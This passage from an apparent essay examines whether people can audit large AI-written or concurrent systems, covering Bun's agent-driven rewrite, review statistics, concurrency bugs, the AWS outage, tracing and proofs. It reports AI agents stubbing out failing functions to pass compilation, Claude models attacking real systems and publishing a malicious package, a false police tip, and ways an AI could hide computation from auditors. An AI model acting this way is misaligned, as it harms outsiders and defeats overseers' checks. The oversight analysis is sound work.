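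At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 weeks of full-time work, to read 535,496 lines. About 30 people working eight hours a day could finish in the same 11 days. Keeping up with the agents at their peak would take 390 people.

Those figures use the size of the old program, and the new one is larger. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July. (The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the Zig figure leaves out comments.)

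| What a reviewer would read | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Full-time weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Zig code | 535,496 | 2,677 | 67 |
| The Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 3,900 | 98 |
| All lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | 5,046 | 126 |

Sumner didn't try to read it all. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and read over the resulting guide himself. The agents first translated three files as a trial. During the main run, he monitored their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the AI reviewers, at least two of which checked each change, and the problem stopped within hours.

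Before merging, he checked that these reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He also relied on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. He merged the translation after every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

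Sumner later counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and his team fixed all of them. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". He and his team work for Anthropic, so they aren't neutral about Claude, but a failure in such widely used software would have been hard to hide.

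Careful reading might not have caught all of the regressions either, because most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program performed an action inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. The Rust version had a nearly identical line, and a reviewer who compared the two would have seen what looked like a faithful translation. But Rust leaves assertions of that kind out of the version users receive, so the action was left out too. As a result, a feature that reloads changed files broke for some users, even though everything worked in the developers' own builds.

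So a team can successfully change half a million lines of code when nobody has read them all. But this case was unusually favourable. The agents kept the old program's structure, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will also understand the Rust. In Naur's terms, the team still had its theory of the program. The team could also judge the new version against the old one, for which people had already built a large set of tests. A system that rewrote itself to do something new would have no such original to compare with.

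### Who reads what agents write

Most changes are much smaller than Sumner's, and a person could read them one by one. Programmers usually submit such a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can discuss before someone merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, in projects with at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, other agents were the only reviewers of nearly 23%, and people took some recorded part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

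Duma and colleagues also looked at projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, where the difference in human participation almost disappears. The overall difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped checking what AI writes.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by agents | Some recorded human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
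| Agent-written, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human-written, same projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure therefore probably depends more on which projects are in the sample than on who wrote the code. In the projects with both kinds, about 70% of changes had no recorded human review, whoever wrote them. Even this comparison is rough, because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

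The records can understate or overstate how much people read. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment leaves no record of having read it. People can also comment after reading very little. Of the 11,118 comments that people left on agent-written changes, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, and another 7% were commands to automatic tools. Duma and colleagues counted the rest as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as well as detailed criticism.

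Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written changes, and respondents relied less on test coverage. Reasoning through cases is slow, and it is where the limits of working memory matter most.

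People may not handle a long queue of changes the way they report in a survey, but review records show some sign of extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman et al., 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That analysis covers only changes people discussed, so its result can hold even if people never comment on most agent-written changes.

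A reviewer can put in more effort and still misunderstand a change. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who write a change find out fairly quickly if they have misunderstood the code, because they can't get the change to work. Someone who reviews a change that already passes its tests gets no such warning. Spinellis adds that people tend to overestimate how well they can explain how even familiar devices work, such as sewing machines and can openers, and that AI-written code looks plausible when it is wrong.

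*Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions to code. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether each revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but the developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

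## Why interacting threads are harder to follow than long programs

Reading twice as many lines takes a reviewer about twice as long. Adding threads may not lengthen a program, because they can all run the same routine. The bank's deposit routine, for example, has three steps whether two cash machines run it or two thousand. But adding threads multiplies the number of ways the program can run.

### Counting the orders

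Two deposits make six steps. If these could happen in any order whatever, there would be 6! = 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. But machine A always reads before it adds and adds before it writes, so only one of the 3! = 6 arrangements of its own steps is possible. The same goes for machine B. The number of interleavings is therefore 720 / (6 × 6) = 20. For threads with p₁ steps, p₂ steps and so on, the same reasoning gives:

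(p₁ + p₂ + …)! / (p₁! × p₂! × …)

The balance is correct only if one machine finishes before the other starts, which happens in two of the 20 possible orders. In the other 18, the bank loses a dollar. But the orders aren't equally likely. A deposit takes a tiny fraction of a second, so two customers seldom overlap, and far fewer than nine in ten deposits go wrong.

| Threads | Steps in each | Possible orders |
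|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 4 | 34,650 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.4 × 10⁹² |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | a number with about 5.6 million digits |

If ten threads all run the same ten-line routine, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour could read the code in three minutes. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need more than 10⁷⁵ years to check every order in which the threads' steps could run. The last row of the table allows each thread only one step, but its thread count is closer to the sceptic's "few million threads". Printing the number of possible orders in that row would take more than 1,800 pages at 3,000 digits a page.

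### Most orders make no difference

These figures overstate how hard the task is. When a cash machine adds a dollar to its own copy of the balance, the timing doesn't affect the other machine. Only the order in which the machines read and write the shared balance matters. Each machine reads once and writes once, so there are six possible orders. Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, list all six for two threads that update a shared number in this way. Two give the right total, and the other four all give the same wrong one.

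The reduction is larger for larger programs. Three threads of four steps have 34,650 orders, but only 90 that matter if each thread touches something shared in two of its steps. On the same assumption, ten threads of ten steps go from 10⁹² orders to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, which is still too many for anyone to read through.

It also helps to count situations instead of orders. A system's state space is the set of all situations it can reach. If the ten threads share nothing, the situation at any moment depends only on how many steps each thread has finished, from zero to ten, so there are 11¹⁰ situations, or about 26 billion. Sharing adds to the total, because threads that have made the same progress can leave different values behind. For example, when both cash machines have finished, the balance may be $201 or $202.

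Even the million threads may be easy to deal with. Suppose each adds a dollar to the same account in one uninterruptible step. The final balance is then the same in every order. Or suppose the account holds one dollar and each thread sends the message "withdraw if there is enough". Which thread gets the dollar depends on the order, so there are a million possible outcomes, but none of them leaves the account overdrawn. A reviewer can be sure of that without looking at any of the orders.

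Hadarean and colleagues studied a property of this kind, in which a shared number starts at zero, N threads each add one to it, and a further thread checks that it doesn't exceed N. With N = 10, the threads' steps can run in about 5 × 10¹⁶ orders, but the property clearly holds because each thread adds at most one. Yet they proved that a common method of automatic proof needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as a factorial, for both ways they tried stating the problem. A person who sees the right argument does much better than the tool, though the argument depends on knowing everything that can write to the number.

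### People, threads or sheer numbers

Herb Sutter and James Larus attributed part of the difficulty to human limits in ACM Queue's *Software and the Concurrency Revolution*. Writing as chip makers were starting to put several processors on one chip, they said that people are "quickly overwhelmed by concurrency" and that even careful people miss possible interleavings, but they cited no experiment. Lee quoted the passage and disagreed, arguing that people could hardly survive in the physical world if they couldn't reason about many things happening at once. Hillel Wayne, who writes specifications for concurrent systems, makes the same point in *What makes concurrency so hard?* (Computer Things newsletter, 2024), using driving a car as his example.

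Reviewing interacting threads differs somewhat from driving, because a driver can see the other cars and react to them, while a reviewer has to think of an order of events that may not have happened yet.

In a closer test in 2006, 66 students in the first week of their first computing course answered a question about selling concert tickets. A seller on the phone finds the best seats available, marks them as unavailable and then takes payment. The students had to say what problems would arise if several sellers worked at once, and how to avoid them. All but two saw that two sellers might sell the same seat, and 47 suggested at least one reasonable remedy. A common one was to give each seller a separate section of the hall, so that they no longer shared any seats.

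So beginners can recognise a race condition in everyday terms. But the question more or less gave away where the problem was, and only six explicitly described how the sellers' steps could interleave. Some suggested faster computers, which would make double sales rarer without preventing them. Others only moved the conflict from buying a seat to reserving it. In *Gardeners and cinema tickets* (2001), Yifat Ben-David Kolikant reported persistent difficulties among Israeli high-school students who had already studied computing. They tended to assume that nothing could happen between a seller checking a seat and updating the record.

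Wayne accepts that people can mistake several steps for a single action, but he mainly blames the size of the state space. In his example, a system has two million possible states but reaches only 1% of them, or 20,000, in practice. Someone who reasons correctly about 99.9% of those still misses 20, and the fault may be in any of them.

Lee blames threads themselves, because any thread can change shared memory at any moment unless the programmer prevents it. His main example is the observer pattern, a common piece of code. At the bank, whenever a balance changes, the program might store the new balance, then go down a list and send it to each person. This works with one thread, but if there are two, one may add a name while the other is going down the list, and the program crashes.

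The obvious fix is a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use the list. But suppose a thread holds this lock while it sends a notice, and sending the notice requires a second lock. If another thread holds the second lock and is waiting for the first, both will wait forever, which is called a deadlock. A cleverer version copies the list and releases the lock before sending the notices. But then two threads can update the balance in one order and send their notices in the other, leaving everyone on the list with the wrong balance.

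Each version looks right until someone thinks of an order of execution that breaks it. Lee's own research group wrote part of the program Ptolemy II in early 2000. Reviewers, including concurrency experts, approved the design and the code. The group's tests ran every line, but that is very different from testing every order in which the threads could run those lines. Many people used the program, and it ran without trouble until it deadlocked on 26 April 2004.

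Sutter and Larus add that correct pieces of code may not stay correct when combined. Suppose the bank transfers money by adding it to one account and then subtracting it from another. A lock protects each action, but a thread that reads both accounts between the two actions will count the money twice. A reviewer who has checked both routines still has to consider how their steps interact, and Halford's limit of about four variables applies to that task.

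Lee warned in 2006 that if programmers used threads more intensively, the next generation of computers would become "nearly unusable". That hasn't happened, although ordinary phones now run many threads on several processors. Sutter and Larus called concurrency a "solved problem" in many server programs, and their reason may partly explain why. A website can run thousands of copies of the same code, each handling its own request and sharing data only through a database that keeps the copies from interfering with one another. The number of threads is therefore a poor measure of how hard a program is to follow. The sceptic's example is hard because its threads run different code and are "all interacting".

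### Two threads and four memory accesses

In large programs, most threads interact closely with only a few others. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 real concurrency bugs (faults that depend on the timing of threads) in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. These programs had one to four million lines of code, and the servers among them could run hundreds or thousands of threads.

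For each bug, Lu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of steps that would always produce the fault when executed in a particular order. In 101 of the 105 cases (96%), these steps involved at most two threads. In 97 cases (92%), there were at most four steps, each a read or write of shared data or, for deadlocks, an operation on a lock or similar resource.

One of the MySQL bugs needed only three accesses to shared data. A thread checked that a piece of text existed and then printed it, but another thread could delete the text in between and crash the program. In a Mozilla bug, one thread started a second thread and then recorded where to find it. The second thread sometimes ran so quickly that it looked for this record before the first had written it.

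These results support the optimistic view, because the explanation of a fault can be very short even when the program has millions of lines. A tool may also be able to find most faults without trying every order. A run with 100 accesses has about 3.9 million groups of four, far fewer than the 10⁹² orders for ten threads of ten steps.

But someone or something still has to find the right four accesses. A computer can make a million accesses in a fraction of a second, and these form about 4 × 10²² possible groups of four. The faults are also hard to reproduce. One person who worked on Mozilla all day saw one bug only once a day. In another case, the programmers couldn't reproduce the fault, so they guessed at the cause and wrote a fix that was wrong.

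Such mistakes were fairly common. Of the 57 Mozilla bugs, 17 had at least one faulty repair before the correct one, for a total of 23 faulty repairs. Six of these only made the original bug rarer, and five introduced new concurrency bugs.

The sample probably favours simple faults, because Lu and colleagues chose bugs that programmers had already fixed and clearly explained. A fault that needs a dozen threads to act in one exact order might never be fixed and explained. One bug in the sample suggests that faults caused by the number of threads might also be missing. MySQL's programmers assumed that a long wait for a lock meant the server was stuck, so they had one thread shut the server down if any other thread waited too long. With 2,048 working threads, long waits were normal and the server kept crashing, which no small group of accesses can explain.

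### Messages, crashes and reboots

When the threads run on different machines, late messages and crashes greatly increase the number of possible runs. Wayne points out that this number triples if one step can send either of two messages or crash.

Leesatapornwongsa's 2017 dissertation, *Unearthing Concurrency and Scalability Bugs in Cloud-Scale Distributed Systems*, includes TaxDC, a study of 104 bugs in Cassandra, HBase, Hadoop MapReduce and ZooKeeper. These four programs store data, process it or coordinate work across many machines. The machines have no common clock, and programmers can easily make wrong assumptions about which message will arrive first. In one bug, a machine received the instruction to stop a task before the instruction to start it. It ignored the first instruction because it had nothing to stop, then followed the second and started a task that should not have run.

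Badly timed messages triggered 64% of the bugs, badly timed crashes or reboots triggered 32%, and the other 4% needed both. In 92% of cases, a single badly timed event was enough. Lu and colleagues found something similar on single machines, but in these distributed systems, the system often had to be in an unusual situation before that event could do harm. About 63% of the bugs required at least one fault, such as a crash or a lost connection. About 80% involved more than one protocol (a procedure the machines follow to coordinate their work).

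One ZooKeeper bug takes 23 steps to describe. A machine that keeps a copy of some records restarts after a crash and begins catching up with the leader, the machine that coordinates updates. Update 15 arrives before the machine has caught up, so it puts the update in memory but not on disk. Once it has caught up, it saves update 16 in both places. If it then crashes again, it loses update 15 but keeps update 16. When it restarts, the leader sends it everything from update 17 onwards. Its copy now lacks update 15, which the other copies have, and no machine has reported an error.

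Of the 104 bugs, 47% produced no explicit error at first. Half took two weeks or longer to resolve, and a quarter took at least 48 days. One Cassandra bug needed three separate pairs of messages to arrive in the wrong order, and Leesatapornwongsa reports that the researchers needed a full day to study it, even with the programmers' description.

Many of the repairs were simple, such as ignoring a late message or handling an early one later. In a review of *TaxDC*, Murat Demirbas objected that the simple repairs make the problem look easier than it is, because programmers have to find a bug before they can fix it. Leesatapornwongsa acknowledges that the most complicated bugs may be missing from studies like these because they are harder to fix.

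### How Amazon lost an address

In October 2025, a race condition between automated programs disrupted Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for more than 14 hours. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many AWS services use. Programs connect to DynamoDB by name, and DNS, the internet's naming system, translates the name into the numeric addresses of machines that can answer. These addresses change often as AWS adds machines and others fail, so AWS updates them automatically.

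AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this worked. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines to use for each DNS name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They ran independently in different places so one could carry on if another failed. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then worked through the list of names.

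Late on 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow. The Planner kept writing newer plans in the meantime, and this is what happened next:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, which is true | |
| 2 | Falls behind and has to retry several names | |
| 3 | | Takes a much newer plan and applies it to every name |
| 4 | | Starts to clean up plans much older than its own |
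| 5 | Reaches DynamoDB's main name and replaces the newer plan with its old one | |
| 6 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now the one in use |

After the last step, the main name had no addresses. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair them by hand. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time it applied its plan, just as a cash machine can write a wrong balance based on an old reading.

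Locks didn't prevent this. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, said in a talk that the Enactors used a lock for each name so that they would take turns (Kazuya posted an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The team thought it would be safe for the Enactors to work at the same time, but added the locks because simultaneous changes were hard to reason about. A lock can make two programs take turns without ensuring that the later one has up-to-date information. This is one reason programmers used locks to fix only 20 of the 74 non-deadlock bugs in Lu and colleagues' sample.

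The locks may even have contributed to the problem. According to the summary posted with the transcript, the slow Enactor fell behind because of unusual delays in getting locks. The summary also mentions three Enactors, but AWS's written account describes a race between two.

By AWS's account, the race fits the pattern in the two studies of bugs. It needs two Enactors and four events: the early check, the newer plan, the older plan and the deletion. Once AWS had explained the race, outsiders could model it. Younas (2025) set out to reproduce a simplified version with a model checker, a tool that searches the states a program can reach, but acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. AWS already knew about such tools. In the forum thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus Kuppe pointed to a 2022 paper in which Amazon described using one on the procedure that keeps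 DynamoDB's copies of data consistent. But the race was in the programs that managed DynamoDB's addresses.

Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services took much longer to recover. AWS also rents out virtual machines, and the program that manages the physical servers they run on relied on DynamoDB for regular checks. The program had to keep renewing its lease on each server, and during the outage the leases began to expire.

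When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to restore the leases on a very large number of servers. This took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and the program had to queue them again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they began to limit new work and restart some of the machines at 4:14. The leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network updates still left some new virtual machines without a working connection. As a result, automatic health checks took healthy equipment out of service, and engineers had to turn off part of that safety system.

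In the queue of leases, each attempt was reasonable, but together the attempts kept the program from ever finishing. No short list of steps in the wrong order explains this. Wayne calls it a liveness bug and considers such bugs much harder to reason about, because the system may never enter a state that is wrong in itself. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, likewise treats the race as only the trigger and attributes the outage's size to deeper weaknesses.

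AWS had not foreseen the chain of events, but it explained all of it before the end of October. The sceptic's second premise is therefore more convincing about predicting what a large system will do than about explaining a failure afterwards. The explanation still took more work than necessary, because the DNS records had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names. These made no difference to the Enactors, but Howard said they slowed down the tired engineers working out what had gone wrong that night.

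## What a complete record of a run can tell an auditor

Engineers who explain a failure afterwards, as AWS's did, work largely from traces of what the programs did. The LessWrong commenter who defended inspection suggested making traces compulsory. Whenever the AI acted, changed its long-term memory or modified itself, it might have to hand over a complete trace of the computation behind that step. Auditors would check only some of these traces, and cryptography would keep the AI from predicting which ones.

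A "complete computational trace" has a precise meaning even for a few million interacting threads, and Leslie Lamport published most of the definition in 1978. The sceptic was right to ask what it would mean, since nobody can observe the state of such a system at any one instant.

### Before, after and neither

A complete trace of one thread lists its steps in order. Merging the lists from several machines by clock time can put events in the wrong order, because the machines' clocks disagree. If cash machine A's clock runs a second fast, the merged list may show the account's computer receiving A's message before A sent it. *Logical clocks*, lecture notes from Rutgers, adds that when thousands of servers are busy, many events will share a timestamp. Sorting by time can also impose an order on unrelated events.

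Lamport (1978), in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*, defined the order of events without using clock time. One event happened before another if at least one of these is true:

1. Both took place in the same thread, and the first came earlier.
2. The first was the sending of a message, and the second was its receipt.
3. A chain of such links leads from the first to the second.

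Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Neither can have influenced the other through the system's own messages, though they need not have been simultaneous.

Suppose A and B each take a dollar and send the account's computer a message to add it, and A's message arrives first.

| Machine | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machine A | takes a dollar | sends its message |
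| Cash machine B | takes a dollar | sends its message |
| Account's computer | receives A's message | receives B's message |

The account's computer receives B's message last. Of the other five events, three form a chain (A takes the dollar, A sends its message, the account's computer receives it) and two form another (B takes the dollar, B sends its message). Nothing links the two chains, so there are 5! / (3! × 2!) = 10 ways to list all six events in order. All ten fit the record, which is why computer scientists say that a distributed run has a partial order. An auditor cannot tell which list is the true one, but doesn't need to, because in all ten the account's computer receives A's message first and ends with the same balance.

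So a complete trace of the sceptic's system would list each thread's steps, match each message received with the message sent, and record the order in which threads read and wrote each item in any memory they share. Millions of threads would make this trace enormous, but its meaning would still be definite.

Lamport also gave a way to number the events. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it by one for each event, and attaches the number to any message it sends. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the number attached. In the example, A's events get the numbers 1 and 2, B's also get 1 and 2, and the two receipts get 3 and 4. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before. A's first event has a lower number than B's second, although the two are concurrent. Breaking ties by machine name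 puts all the events in a single list, which is useful when machines have to agree on whose turn it is. An auditor reading this list should remember that part of its order is only a convention.

The record can also miss a cause outside the system, as Lamport pointed out. If a customer deposits a dollar at A and then phones a relative, who withdraws it at B, the phone call connects the two events but no machine records it. The record is therefore complete only for the channels the system records, and a program trying to conceal its actions might look for an unrecorded one.

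### One request in a thousand

Large companies routinely trace their distributed systems, though they record much less than the commenter wanted. Google's Dapper, which its engineers described in 2010, follows individual requests. When someone runs a search, the first server gives the request an identifying number and sends that number with every call to another server. Each server records when it started and finished its part, and which call it was answering. Engineers can later assemble these records into a tree and see how long each part took. Google added the recording code to a few libraries that most of its programs already used, so other programmers rarely had to think about it.

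Google's tracing system, Dapper, recorded only about one request in 1,024 on busy services, because tracing every request made web search about 16% slower to respond in Google's tests. The sampled traces still came to more than a terabyte a day. By 2017, Facebook's comparable system, Canopy, was processing over a billion traces a day.

A sample is enough for questions about averages. If Dapper keeps one request in 1,024, engineers can multiply the sampled total by 1,024 to get an estimate that is correct on average. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affects five requests a day, the chance that the day's sample includes any of them is about 0.5%, and engineers would wait about 205 days on average to see the first one.

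Dapper keeps or drops each request as a whole, so that its parts stay together. But the lost deposit involves two requests, each of which looks normal without the other. If the tracing system independently keeps one in 1,024 requests, it will keep both in only about one in a million such accidents.

### The arithmetic of random checks

The commenter's auditors would be looking for fraud, which raises the same problem. Suppose that a fraction f of the steps in a trace is bad, and that an auditor checks k steps chosen at random and always recognises a bad one. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one bad step is:

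1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of steps that are bad | Checks | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.1% |

If a fraction f of the steps are bad, an auditor needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. That number doesn't depend on the length of the trace, which helps the commenter's case. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the auditor has good evidence that fewer than one step in 1,000 is bad, whether the trace has a million steps or a trillion. Random checks will probably soon catch a program that skims a dollar from one deposit in 1,000. But if a program needs only one bad step, such as a single transfer of all the bank's money, a random audit will almost certainly miss it in a trace of a billion steps.

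The formula assumes that the AI can't change its trace after learning which steps the auditor will check. Cryptography can guarantee this. The AI computes a short fingerprint of each step, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. It gives the auditor this final fingerprint before the auditor chooses which steps to check. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds of pairing, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. When the auditor asks to see a step, the AI supplies that step and 30 fingerprints, about a kilobyte in all, and the auditor uses them to recompute the final fingerprint. If the AI has changed the step, the result won't match the fingerprint it gave earlier.

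This method prevents later changes to the trace but doesn't make it true, so the auditor also has to redo the step and check that it follows from the one before. An AI might still hand over a correct trace of a harmless computation while secretly running another. The commenter apparently thought the second computation would use enough extra energy for people to detect it. That seems hard to rely on in a system of millions of threads, where normal variation in energy use could hide a small extra calculation.

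A bad step also may not look bad on its own. An auditor who checks the lost deposit one step at a time will approve every step. Most of the concurrency bugs that Lu and colleagues studied involved up to four accesses to shared data. If an auditor looks at a random 1% of all steps, the chance of seeing all four accesses in a particular four-access bug is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

Auditors can do better by choosing what to check, such as everything that touched one account or every transfer above a certain size. The commenter partly does this already by proposing traces at the points where the AI acts or changes itself. If the AI modified itself ten times a day, auditors could check all ten changes instead of a sample. They would still have to understand each trace well enough to judge it.

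### Proving every step at once

A random audit can easily miss a bad step because the error is in only one place. A succinct proof of computation, a short certificate that a program ran correctly, gets round this by spreading the error out. The machine that ran the program writes the run as a table with one row for each step, and then encodes the table as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The rules for the steps, such as "after adding one, the balance is one higher", become an equation:

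C(x) = Q(x) × Z(x)

Each row has its own value of x. The machine calculates C from the table so that C is zero at a row's value exactly when that row obeys the rules. Z is a fixed polynomial that is zero at every row's value. If all the rows obey the rules, C is zero wherever Z is, so Z divides C exactly and the machine can supply the quotient Q. If even one row is wrong, no polynomial Q satisfies C = Q × Z.

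The auditor then tests the equation at one random value of x. Two different polynomials of degree at most D can agree at no more than D values. For a run of a billion steps, D might be about four billion, while x can take about 2¹²⁸ values, so the chance that a false equation passes the test is below one in 10²⁸. A random audit with a million checks would miss the same bad step 99.9% of the time. Real systems need further checks, mainly to ensure that the machine committed to its polynomials before it received x, and these make the chance of error somewhat larger. The final proof is small and takes very little time to check.

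Producing a proof that a program ran correctly takes far more work than running the program. Ethereum, a public network for payments and programs, adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and an ordinary computer can execute a block in well under a second. By the end of 2025, several groups could prove nearly every block in about ten seconds, but they needed a rack of graphics processors that could cost up to about $100,000. Neural networks also take a lot of work to prove. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion learned numbers.

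Proving had been many times slower and more expensive at the beginning of 2025, and it may well have become cheaper again during 2026. But it would have to take far less computation before a system of millions of threads could prove everything it did without becoming extremely slow. The security of the proofs is also still changing. Late in 2025, mathematicians disproved an assumption that several fast proving systems had used to keep their proofs short, and the developers had to work out how secure the proofs still were.

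A valid proof shows only that a particular program, given particular inputs, produced a particular output. In the bank example, the inputs include the order of the cash machines' steps, so the bank could attach a valid proof to a balance of $201 when it should be $202. Proofs about the code itself, which cover all possible runs, can rule out the lost dollar. But neither kind of proof shows that the program was the right one to run, as the example of the sorting routine that raised customers' fees illustrates.

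So succinct proofs give an auditor a narrow kind of property assurance. The auditor doesn't have to read the trace and may never see it. The proofs address the worry that an AI might fake its records, but an auditor who wants to know what the AI is trying to do still has to interpret those records.

### Every transistor in three video games

Many neuroscientists believe that people would understand the brain if they had enough data. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this belief in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a chip that ran home computers and game consoles in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers already understood the chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check their answers. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors, recorded what each one did while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the records as neuroscientists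 analyse recordings of brain cells.

They could also do experiments that nobody can do on a brain. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some stopped one game from starting but not the other two. Each transistor does a small part of some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games happen to depend on different ones, so a neuroscientist who called these the "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. Other analyses found that the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though those transistors did nothing directly connected with brightness. The methods found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but didn't reveal how the chip was organised.

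This is good evidence that a complete record can leave people ignorant of how a system works, even when the system is small and nothing in it is concealed. It doesn't show that nobody could have worked out the design. The simulation existed because enthusiasts had photographed a 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed its circuit, which they could do partly because they knew how engineers build chips. An auditor at the bank would have the source code, variable names and colleagues to ask, none of which Jonas and Kording allowed themselves. They were closer to someone with a record of every number inside a neural network, for which no engineer drew up a design.

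### What the model wrote about itself

Transcripts of AI agents are much easier to read than records of transistors because they list each action an agent took, usually with the reasoning it wrote in plain language. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

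Before this, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January.

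Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. Reading those at a minute each would have taken one person working full time more than 70 years. The search found the same four incidents again, which comprised seven runs, and no others as serious. If each run was a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. The filter did much better because by then people knew what to look for.

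Even after the right transcript was found, its meaning was unclear. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The same reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's newer automatic monitors into missing the incident.

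Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on with the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even a complete trace covers only one run, so an auditor who wants to know what the system would have done in other circumstances has to run it again. Anthropic could do this because it had the model and could rebuild the situation. It would be much harder with millions of interacting threads, or with a system that had since rewritten itself.

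### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers a far simpler case. It describes several kinds of action that the company's models should not have taken, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

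In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip through the page's form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer.

The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

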